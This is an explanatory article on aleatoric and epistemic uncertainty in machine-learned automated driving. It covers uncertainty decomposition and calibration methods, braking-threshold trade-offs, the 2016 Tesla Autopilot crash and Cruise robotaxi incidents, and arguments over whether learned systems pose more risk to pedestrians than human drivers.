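# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine-learned driving, and the risk compared with human drivers

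## Learned driving systems and the two kinds of uncertainty

An automated driving system uses sensors, software and actuators to do some or all of the driving. Engineers now build much of the software by machine learning instead of writing rules, such as rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They fit a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, to labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The network's outputs on the road are estimates, sometimes poor ones, and the vehicle has to steer and brake based on them.

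Researchers divide the uncertainty in such estimates into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, or from information missing in the scene or the sensor data, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could in principle reduce it. Human drivers also act on uncertain information. The dispute is over whether learned systems are more dangerous than people when they do so, especially to pedestrians.

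### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb between two parked vans at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The car will reach her in about three seconds.

A self-driving car's cameras record a pedestrian as a small patch of pixels. Its lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, gets a few points back from her coat, and its radar measures the speed of objects that reflect radio waves. The software first detects objects by finding the regions of this data that contain them. It then classifies each object as a pedestrian, cyclist, car or other category, usually with a score. Tracking links detections from one frame to the next, so that patches recorded a tenth of a second apart count as one person with one velocity. These three steps make up *perception*, which produces a list of objects with positions, classes and speeds.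 *Prediction* uses the list to estimate where each road user will go over the next few seconds, including whether the pedestrian will wait or step out. *Planning* picks a path and a speed for the car, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Corbière (2022) warns in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis written partly at the car-parts maker Valeo, that a mistake in low-level perception can spread upward into the driving decision. If the detector misses the woman, the later stages get no information about her, and the planner treats the kerb as empty. If the classifier labels her a post, the predictor will expect her to stay still. Delay is also dangerous, because the car travels nearly seven metres if the system takes half a second to classify her.

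A driving system does not have to learn every step. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, described cars as using learning to identify and track the things around them. In 2022, Corbière found that deep learning was still used mostly for perception, and he described forecasting other road users' paths as a promising line of research. He also noted the first end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a steering angle and acceleration. Hu (2022), in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, trained a model of this kind on camera images and recordings of expert driving to jointly predict the fixed scene, the moving road users and the car's own actions.

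Uncertainty remains when the steps are merged. A purely end-to-end system does not have to list the woman as a separate object, so its single steering and braking command combines doubt about whether she is there with doubt about whether she will cross. Merging the steps may well improve the driving, since no stage discards information that a later one could use, but it also leaves investigators fewer intermediate outputs to examine after a crash.

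### Who is watching the road

A *driver-assistance* system steers and brakes while a human remains responsible for watching the road. A *driverless* system does all the driving within set limits, and no human has to take over in the moment. SAE International, an engineering body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driver monitors the surroundings up to Level 2, and the system does so from Level 3. Level 3 still relies on a human to take over on request, so only Levels 4 and 5 are driverless in the sense used here.

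When a driver-assistance system misses a pedestrian, the human driver is supposed to catch the mistake. The system's crash record therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and either can be responsible for a poor record. The NTSB notes that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks of passive vigilance. A driverless car has no human driver to catch the mistake, so the software itself has to slow down or stop, which makes the comparison between machine and human much cleaner.

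Both kinds of system have an *operational design domain*, which is the range of roads, places, weather, light and speeds in which the manufacturer intends them to drive. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* that designers cannot account for every detail of the world in advance, so they choose a subset of situations and base the safety requirements on it. A driverless system has to keep to its domain by itself, while driver assistance has often relied on drivers to follow the limits in the owner's manual.

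### Chance and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give every answer a probability of one half. That person could find the word's meaning in a dictionary, but there is nothing they could practically look up to learn how the coin will land.

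Sun glare is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty in perception. Corbière cites it along with raindrops on the camera, and both spoil the image however well the network was trained. Another example is a distant pedestrian who returns only three lidar points, which could also come from a sign or a bush. Prediction involves aleatoric uncertainty too, such as whether a woman standing at the kerb will cross. Of a hundred people standing as she does, some will cross and some will not, and even a perfect model of kerbside behaviour would give only the proportion who cross.

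Epistemic uncertainty in perception arises when a car encounters something missing from its training data. Corbière's examples are a rickshaw and, for a car whose developers collected their data in California, a snow-covered road in Russia. The image is fine in both cases. For prediction, Varshney and Alemzadeh point to moving objects that follow paths absent from the training data. If a man walks backwards across the lane while guiding a reversing lorry, for example, the detector may find him easily but the predictor may still predict the wrong direction.

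Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes (road, footpath, car and so on) and to output both kinds of uncertainty for each pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty rose along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty rose where the scene was hard to interpret. In one failure, the network did not mark out the footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty rose there. They argued that with the large datasets common in vision, modelling aleatoric uncertainty brings the most benefit, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But modelling aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

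Engineers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. The term is easy to confuse with "outside the operational design domain", but an input can be one without being the other. Snow may be outside a car's domain because its developers ruled it out, even though they are familiar with it. A person in a carnival costume may appear within the domain, on a sunny day in the right city, and still resemble nothing in the training set. Arnez and colleagues consider out-of-distribution inputs more dangerous, because a network can give a wrong answer to them with high confidence and nobody has planned for them.

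Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that if a system must decide at once, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant, and Corbière says much the same about a car that only has to choose whether to raise an alarm. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when there is time to wait or to learn. A car that slows as it approaches a distant figure collects more lidar points from it and becomes less uncertain, but getting closer to a rickshaw doesn't make it any more familiar. Developers can reduce the uncertainty about rickshaws by collecting more examples, but this won't reduce the uncertainty caused by glare.

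### A boundary that moves

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the modeller holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with two classes of points that overlap when a model has one measurement of each point. More examples will not separate the classes, so the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric. A second measurement may separate them completely. In driving, that measurement might come from a heat-sensing camera that detects a person in dark clothes at night. Corbière adds that a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty may be replaced by epistemic uncertainty.

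The woman at the kerb is more predictable than she first appears. Her choice looks random when the predictor receives only her position and speed, but part of that apparent randomness comes from missing information, which the direction of her gaze can supply.

Uncertainty due to occlusion, where one object hides another, is hard to classify. Suppose a pedestrian steps behind a van. No amount of training will let a system see her in a single camera frame, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. But a system with a memory of earlier frames could keep track of her, and a sensor mounted higher up might detect her over the bonnet. The same uncertainty can therefore reasonably be called epistemic if all obtainable information counts, not only training data. For comparing drivers, the simplest test is whether more training data would reduce the uncertainty, and by that test a hidden pedestrian is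 an aleatoric problem.

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 paper from the engineering company Bosch, Gansch and Adee argue that for most everyday purposes the modeller chooses whether to treat a process as random. For example, a modeller can describe the same two planets with exact orbits under Newton's laws or with a table of probable positions. They also distinguish a third kind of uncertainty, which they call *ontological*, about things the model does not represent. In their example, a team builds a camera system on the assumption that it will meet only cars and pedestrians. In the safety analysis, the team assigns a probability of 0.6 to a car, 0.3 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to something else. The uncertainty from the mix of objects on the road is aleatoric. Uncertainty about how often the classifier confuses a car with a pedestrian is epistemic, and further observation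 will reduce it. The remaining 0.1 is ontological, and the team has to extend the model's categories to deal with it.

Gansch and Adee admit that the border with epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and many machine-learning researchers don't use the extra term. Corbière, for example, classifies his rickshaw, a new class of object, as epistemic. The two-way split is enough for most purposes, but the Bosch example shows a real hazard. A classifier whose only outputs are "car" and "pedestrian" has to divide 100% of the probability between them, whatever is in the road.

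### The 2016 Florida crash

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than automated cars, but one fatal crash did much to bring them into writing about such cars. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on a highway near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package for holding speed, following distance and lane. An oncoming lorry turned left across the road. The car hit the side of the lorry's trailer at 74 miles per hour and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. Neither he nor Autopilot had braked.

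On 30 June, Tesla said in a blog post quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". The crash was immediately labelled "self-driving", as in DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), although the car was not self-driving. By October, Varshney and Alemzadeh were citing the collision as a product of extremely rare circumstances, in a passage on why epistemic uncertainty matters for self-driving cars. They wrongly said that the truck driver was killed. Kendall and Gal opened their 2017 paper with the crash. They wrote that the perception system might have made a better decision, and would likely have avoided disaster, if it had assigned high uncertainty to its error.

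The official findings do not fit that explanation well. The road was dry and the sky was clear. According to the NTSB, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. Poor contrast between a white trailer and a pale sky is still possible, but NHTSA (2017), the federal road-safety regulator, described a more basic obstacle. The camera's classifier used a large set of images of the *rear* of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for it. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the emergency brake activated only when the camera and radar data agreed. None of the manufacturers and suppliers that NHTSA asked had an emergency braking system designed to stop for crossing traffic, and the agency identified no defect.

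The same crash supports at least three diagnoses. On Tesla's account, the image lacked contrast, which is an aleatoric problem. On NHTSA's account, the side of a trailer was out-of-distribution, which is an epistemic problem. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", which places the fault less in any estimate than in where people could use the product. Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer, the lane-keeping part, for highways and limited-access roads, but the software also worked on this road, which had junctions and private driveways. NHTSA's evidence is the most specific about the mechanism, and it casts some doubt on Kendall and Gal's suggestion that better uncertainty estimates might have prevented the crash. A better estimate from the camera would have saved the driver only if the designers had also programmed the car to act on it.

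### The claim and its two readings

The claim under test is that, over the same distance in comparable conditions, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty will lead to more injury crashes when a vehicle relies on machine-learned components than when a human drives.

That sentence may mean more crashes across all the vehicle's driving, or more crashes in particular situations, such as when a pedestrian emerges from behind a van in the dark. To use invented numbers, if human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 98 may be in ordinary traffic and 2 with pedestrians who emerge like that. A driverless fleet with 40 and 10 over the same distance would have half as many crashes in total but five times as many with those pedestrians, so the claim would be true of that situation but false overall. Varshney and Alemzadeh seem to have expected a similar pattern in 2016, when they wrote that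 automation should eliminate human errors but that noisy sensors and unfamiliar scenes brought their own hazards.

Crash rates across a whole fleet measure overall risk, but a good average can hide a cluster of strange failures. Investigating a single crash can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how many other crashes the system avoided.

How a learned driving system compares with a human driver depends heavily on which human is meant. An attentive driver is a harder standard than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to NHTSA's reconstruction of the Florida crash, the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds. An attentive driver would very probably have braked, but the man in the driver's seat did not. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for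 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed his overreliance on Autopilot partly to a design that let him disengage from driving for so long.

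## How uncertainty is calculated and turned into a decision to brake

A detector gives the part of an image showing a woman at the kerb a score between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian", and engineers would like to read that score as a probability. The network might output 0.5 because she is too far away for anyone to make out, or because she is in plain view but wearing something absent from the training data. One network's score isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the usual methods compare the outputs of several networks that all fit the training data.

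### Splitting the entropy

The standard measure of uncertainty about a class is *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question where the probability of "yes" is $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, as in a fair coin toss.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, divide the entropy of a prediction into two parts:

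$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbf{E}_W\big[H[y \mid x, W]\big] + I(y; W \mid x)$$

$x$ is the input, such as an image patch, and $y$ is the unknown answer, such as whether the patch shows a pedestrian. $W$ stands for the network's weights, the values it learns in training. Limited data leave many settings of the weights plausible, and $\mathbf{E}_W$ is an average over those settings, with more plausible ones counting for more. The left-hand side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The term $\mathbf{E}_W[H[y \mid x, W]]$ is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the right weights were known, and it measures the aleatoric part. The term $I(y; W \mid x)$ is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer, so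 it measures the epistemic part.

Averaging over every plausible setting of a large network's parameters is infeasible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the practical substitute of using a handful of models. If $M$ models give the scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar{p}$, then the total uncertainty is the entropy $H(\bar{p})$, the aleatoric part is the average of the models' entropies $H(p_m)$, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still presents this calculation as standard for choosing training data and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

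The table shows the result for three sets of invented scores from five models.

| "Pedestrian" scores | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.0005 from all five | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 |

When the scores are spread out, each model at 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, and the model at 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy across the models is 0.43 bits, so the remaining 0.57 bits of the total are epistemic.

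When all five models give a probability of 0.0005 that a person is present, the calculated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are both close to zero, even if a person is there, because the calculation uses only the models' outputs and not the true label. If the models were trained on the same data, a gap in that data can easily lead all five to the same wrong answer.

### Uncertainty about position

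A car also needs to know where the pedestrian is and where she is going. For a continuous quantity such as distance, engineers often use the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. Depeweg and colleagues split it with a standard rule of probability, the law of total variance:

$$\sigma^2(y \mid x) = \mathbf{E}_W\big[\sigma^2(y \mid x, W)\big] + \sigma^2_W\big(\mathbf{E}[y \mid x, W]\big)$$

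Now $y$ is the woman's position. Each model outputs a best estimate, $\mathbf{E}[y \mid x, W]$, and a variance for the noise around it, $\sigma^2(y \mid x, W)$. The aleatoric part is the average of the noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the best estimates. Suppose five models place her 39, 39.5, 40, 40.5 and 41 metres ahead, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.5 metres. The aleatoric part is 0.25 square metres and the epistemic part is 0.5. The total of 0.75 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.87 metres.

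Variance works less well when there are several distinct possible outcomes. In two seconds the woman may still be at the kerb or may be 3 metres into the road. One model might give each outcome a probability of one half, while another predicts a single broad spread centred on 1.5 metres. These predictions can have the same mean and variance, in which case the variance formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty even though the predictions differ. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for such cases because it depends on the whole shape of each predicted distribution.

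The variance formula also works for classes. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts it partly because mutual information fails some formal requirements, such as the requirement that a measure of epistemic uncertainty be greatest under complete ignorance. For the spread-out scores in the table, the epistemic share of the total is 65% by variance and 57% by entropy, so the share means little unless the engineer also states the measure.

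### Where the several models come from

The most direct method is to train an *ensemble* of networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) starts each network from different random weights and feeds it the same training data in a different random order. The networks end up with different weights, so their outputs can differ on an input unlike the training data. The paper recommends five networks by default and averages their probabilities to get one prediction. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, to make the networks differ more, made the results worse. Such a sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

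Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a drawback in a car. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes a way to get varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally disable it after training. In *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on, pass the same image through the network many times with different units off, and treat the outputs as if they came from different models. Gal and Ghahramani interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference, which means working out how plausible each setting of the weights is, given the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more natural to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. They point out that a real Bayesian estimate has to depend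 on the data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate without reference to the data.

Both methods supply the spread between models. To get the noise in each position estimate, Kendall and Gal have the network output a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its estimate $\hat{y}$. Nobody has to label the training images with the right amount of uncertainty, because the network learns it from the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. For a true position $y$, the loss is

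$$L = \frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

If the estimate is 2 metres out and the network's predicted standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the loss is 7.3, mainly because of the first fraction. With a predicted deviation of 10 metres, the loss is 2.3, mainly because of the logarithm. The loss is lowest, at 1.2, when the predicted deviation is 2 metres, equal to the error. Over many examples, the network learns which kinds of image, such as blurred images or those of distant objects, tend to produce large errors, so it can predict a deviation for a new image without knowing the actual error. For class labels, Kendall and Gal add random noise of a learned size to the network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities.

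An engineer can combine the methods so that each dropout pass, or each member of an ensemble, gives both a position and a variance for the variance formula. On a small artificial dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave better uncertainty estimates than the common shortcut of using only the spread of the best estimates.

### Calibration

All of these calculations treat the networks' scores as probabilities. This is valid only if the scores have good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches actual frequency. For example, about 80% of patches with a score of 0.8 should contain a pedestrian. Calibration is separate from accuracy. If 2% of all patches contain pedestrians, a detector that gives every patch a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish patches with pedestrians from those without.

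The common summary figure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. An engineer sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the fraction that turned out correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the fraction correct and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have scores near 0.9, and 480 of them, or 80%, are real, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. If the other 400 have scores near 0.3 and 120 of them, or 30%, are real, their gap is zero and the ECE is 0.06.

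*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. It favoured *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number that engineers tune on data held back from training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. With only two classes, "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian", it also doesn't change the ranking of patches, so a person who scored lower than a litter bin will still score lower.

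A low average calibration error can hide poor calibration for pedestrians. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) reports an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of less than 0.08 for a system that detects people by sound, yet only about 18% of its "pedestrian" predictions were correct. The system was overconfident when it predicted a pedestrian and underconfident when it predicted that nobody was there. These errors cancelled out because the bins used to calculate ECE mixed both kinds of prediction.

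An object that a detector misses has no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so a calibration measure that counts only detections leaves it out. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024), using such a measure to choose the minimum score for accepting a detection can lead to a threshold near 1.0. This threshold discards almost everything, but the measure favours it because the few remaining detections are nearly all correct. Position estimates need their own check, so *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports calibration errors for an object's class and location separately.

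### When to brake

To turn a probability into an action, a planner needs a measure of how bad each mistake would be, called its loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a classic rule of decision theory, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that needless braking has a loss of 1, a collision has a loss of 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If $p$ is the probability that someone is in the car's path, driving on has an expected loss of $1000p$. Braking has an expected loss of $1-p$, since it is needless only if nobody is there. The two are equal at $p = 1/1001$, so the car should brake when $p$ is above about 0.001. Real planners choose among many speeds and paths, but they make the same kind of trade-off.

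Under this rule, the car brakes for both sets of scores in the table that average 0.5. The expected cost depends only on the average score, so how much of the uncertainty is epistemic doesn't affect the decision. When all five models output 0.0005, the expected cost is 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so the car drives on.

Suppose that people are present in 1% of the scenes with that score. Driving on then has a true expected loss of $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$, against about 1 for braking. The rule picked the wrong action because the probability it received was 20 times too low. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be optimal given a model's beliefs and still be a bad one, because those beliefs may not match reality. The ECE would barely reflect this error. Even if every prediction fell into this one bin, the ECE would be only 0.0095, less than a sixth of the figure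 in the earlier example.

Entropy is a poor guide to this decision too. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the expected cost of the best available action. With the costs used here, that is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, because the car brakes and half of its stops are needless. It is also 0.5 when $p$ is 0.0005, and it peaks at almost 1 near the threshold of 0.001. Entropy is about 160 times higher at 0.5 than at 0.0005, even though the expected cost is the same. A system that became cautious only when entropy was high would therefore be most cautious when $p$ is near 0.5, where braking is clearly the better choice, and barely cautious near the threshold, where the decision is close.

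### The price of a lower threshold

Braking at lower scores helps only if the scores understate the risk. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and take 10,000 scenes with a score of 0.0005. If 1% of them contain a person, braking every time prevents 100 collisions and causes 9,900 needless stops, which is well worth it. If the score is accurate, only five scenes contain a person, so the car makes 9,995 needless stops to prevent five collisions, which together are as bad as 5,000 needless stops. The scores are identical in both cases, so an engineer needs labelled data from similar scenes to tell which one applies.

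Needless stops also add up quickly, because most of what a detector examines is not a person. The 2025 review of calibration metrics notes that the scores of low-confidence detections cluster near zero, so lowering a low threshold slightly can let in many more of them. Suppose a car checks ten patches a second, or 36,000 an hour, and nearly all are empty. If one empty patch in 10,000 scores above the threshold, the car brakes needlessly three or four times an hour. A lower threshold that admits one in 1,000 raises that to about 36.

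At that rate, a penalty of 1 for a needless stop is probably too low, since each stop risks a rear-end collision. If the penalty rises to 10, the best threshold rises to about 0.01, and the car ignores more of the faint detections that the lower threshold was meant to catch. Designers can instead make the car brake only after a detection has lasted for several frames. This filters out brief false alarms but also delays braking for a real pedestrian.

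A threshold that works well in familiar conditions may fail in others. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two methods that tune their thresholds once, on data like the training set, and then apply them in changed conditions such as fog. Neither method can guarantee how many objects the detector will miss in those conditions.

### Is the split sound?

Several researchers have argued since 2024 that the two parts of the formula don't measure what their names suggest, partly because people define the terms in different ways. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case in which training has left only two plausible models, one giving "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Measured by mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum, because the models disagree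 completely. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and by that standard it is close to zero, because training has eliminated all but two. "Irreducible" is also ambiguous, because a network too simple for its task will make some errors however much data it gets, but a better network could remove them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities, including the noise in the data and the average entropy of the current models' predictions. Neither has to equal the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. The average entropy only estimates that remaining uncertainty, often badly. In their very simple simulations, the model was certain to reach the truth eventually, but the corresponding estimate of epistemic uncertainty could still be far off when data were limited.

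The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found none that gave separate estimates of the two kinds. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods that used the formula's split. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in exactly the same order. The correlation can be much lower, though. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports 0.312 for a network trained from scratch, compared with 0.985 for a pretrained one.

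Some of the overlap comes from the formula itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a small ensemble is very confident, the formula forces the epistemic part below the aleatoric part. Suppose four models give a patch a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 0.01. The formula counts 0.016 bits as aleatoric and 0.005 as epistemic, even though only one model gives any chance of a pedestrian. The average score of 0.002 is high enough for the car to brake under the rule above, but an alarm based on the epistemic figure would probably not go off. In the paper's tests on small images, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose when more networks were added to the ensemble.

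*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) casts doubt on even the simplest row of the table, where all five models output 0.5. Young constructed a problem in which a hidden fact largely settles the answer, but the available observations carry no information about that fact. Of the 1 bit of total uncertainty, 0.53 bits are epistemic, because learning the hidden fact would remove them. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, as the networks converged on the same uncertain prediction. Under the formula, almost all of the remaining uncertainty would count as aleatoric. Young also analysed a simplified linear case of networks trained on one fixed dataset, where the disagreement depended on how widely the engineer had spread the random starting weights. Both cases are idealised,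 and practical ensembles fall between them.

Defenders of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty value it mainly as a guide to what to do next. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) calls it crucial for deciding whether to gather more data, and *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) adds that it lets a system target the reducible, epistemic part when abstaining from a prediction or looking for out-of-distribution inputs. Depeweg and colleagues provide some evidence from three small artificial problems, in each of which a network chose its own training examples for 150 rounds. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty produced better predictions than choosing by total entropy in two problems and similar ones in the third. In one problem, epistemic uncertainty was highest in the regions where data were scarce, but total entropy failed to identify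 them.

The critics accept part of this defence. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was useful for selecting data even when it was a poor estimate of long-run uncertainty, perhaps because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next few examples. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms, as long as researchers also state which task an estimate is for.

For a car, a rough split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be enough to show whether a closer look will help or the developers need more examples, and slowing down is sensible in either case. It is much riskier to let the car proceed at full speed because the epistemic figure is low, since that figure can be near zero even when every model is wrong.

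Young also proves that some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink however many examples developers add from the same source, though a single observation from another source can eliminate it. Whether it helps to "collect more data" therefore depends on where the data come from. If a fleet has driven only in California, another million sunny miles there will not reduce its model's uncertainty about how pedestrians look in a snowstorm, so its developers would have to send some cars to where it snows.

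## Why machine learning might raise risk above that of a human driver

A poor probability estimate can make a car drive on when it should brake. Human drivers misjudge scenes too, so expecting more crashes from the machine requires a reason why its mistakes would be more frequent or harder to correct than a person's. Engineers and safety researchers have proposed seven such reasons. Several concern epistemic uncertainty, whereas the machine's sensors and quick reactions help more with aleatoric uncertainty.

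### Best guesses passed down the pipeline

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) warns that a self-driving car can crash even when every stage of its driving system meets its own error target. This happens when one stage passes on a single best guess and the next treats it as fact. In the paper's example, a self-driving car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception stage detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. Without that information, the prediction stage does not forecast a turn, and the planner keeps the car going.

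An example with invented numbers shows how much information is lost when perception passes on only its best guess. Suppose perception gives a 40% probability that a car's indicator is flashing. Of cars with a flashing indicator, 90% turn, against 5% of the others. If perception passes on only "not flashing", prediction puts the chance of a turn at 5%. If perception passes on the 40%, the chance is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%, which is easily high enough to justify slowing down.

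McAllister and colleagues therefore recommend passing the probabilities from each stage to the next. In 2017 they knew of no work on feeding perception's uncertainty into prediction, and they expected that doing so in real time would be extremely difficult. They also recommend training the stages together, because a perception system trained alone may learn as much about the clouds as about the car ahead.

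Developers can remove much of this problem by design, so it is a weakness of particular systems more than of machine learning in general. But neither remedy guarantees that the perception system's probability is accurate. If an indicator is flashing but the perception system puts the probability of that at 0.1%, passing that figure on raises the predicted chance of a turn only from 5% to 5.1%.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

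A network can produce a badly wrong probability when an input is unlike its training data. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor emeritus who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). Developers train a model on dry days and rainy days, and the car then drives on a damp road. The model may treat the road as completely dry or completely wet. On ice, which is far from anything in the data, the model has no basis for responding.

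Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction sites, where people wear such clothes. Koopman uses *edge case* for anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road.

If the network is wrong but confident, its output does not prompt the car to slow down or ask for help. Recognising when to ask is, according to Koopman, a "huge technical challenge" that engineers are far from solving.

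A car doesn't have to recognise something to avoid hitting it. Lidar can measure the distance to a person in a yellow coat even if the camera's network was never trained on such an image, and a planner can stop the car for any solid object in the lane. This works only if the software gives the lidar enough weight. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes the cause in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. According to Cruise, a model had predicted the position of the bus's rear using the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that correctly showed the bus.

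### Judgement in ambiguous scenes

Cummings's own objection is that a driving network guesses what to do from statistical patterns in its training data and cannot reason about the context, or about unobserved factors that a person would think of. She also argues that it cannot assess whether its estimate is good enough to act on.

She illustrates this with another Cruise crash, in June 2022. The robotaxi began a left turn between two cars along a feasible path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction. It had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius carried on and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars.

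Koopman gives a subtler case. Someone standing with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably a pedestrian, so the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the sign is on a loose pole, the person is probably a construction worker, so the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, which any good training set would include.

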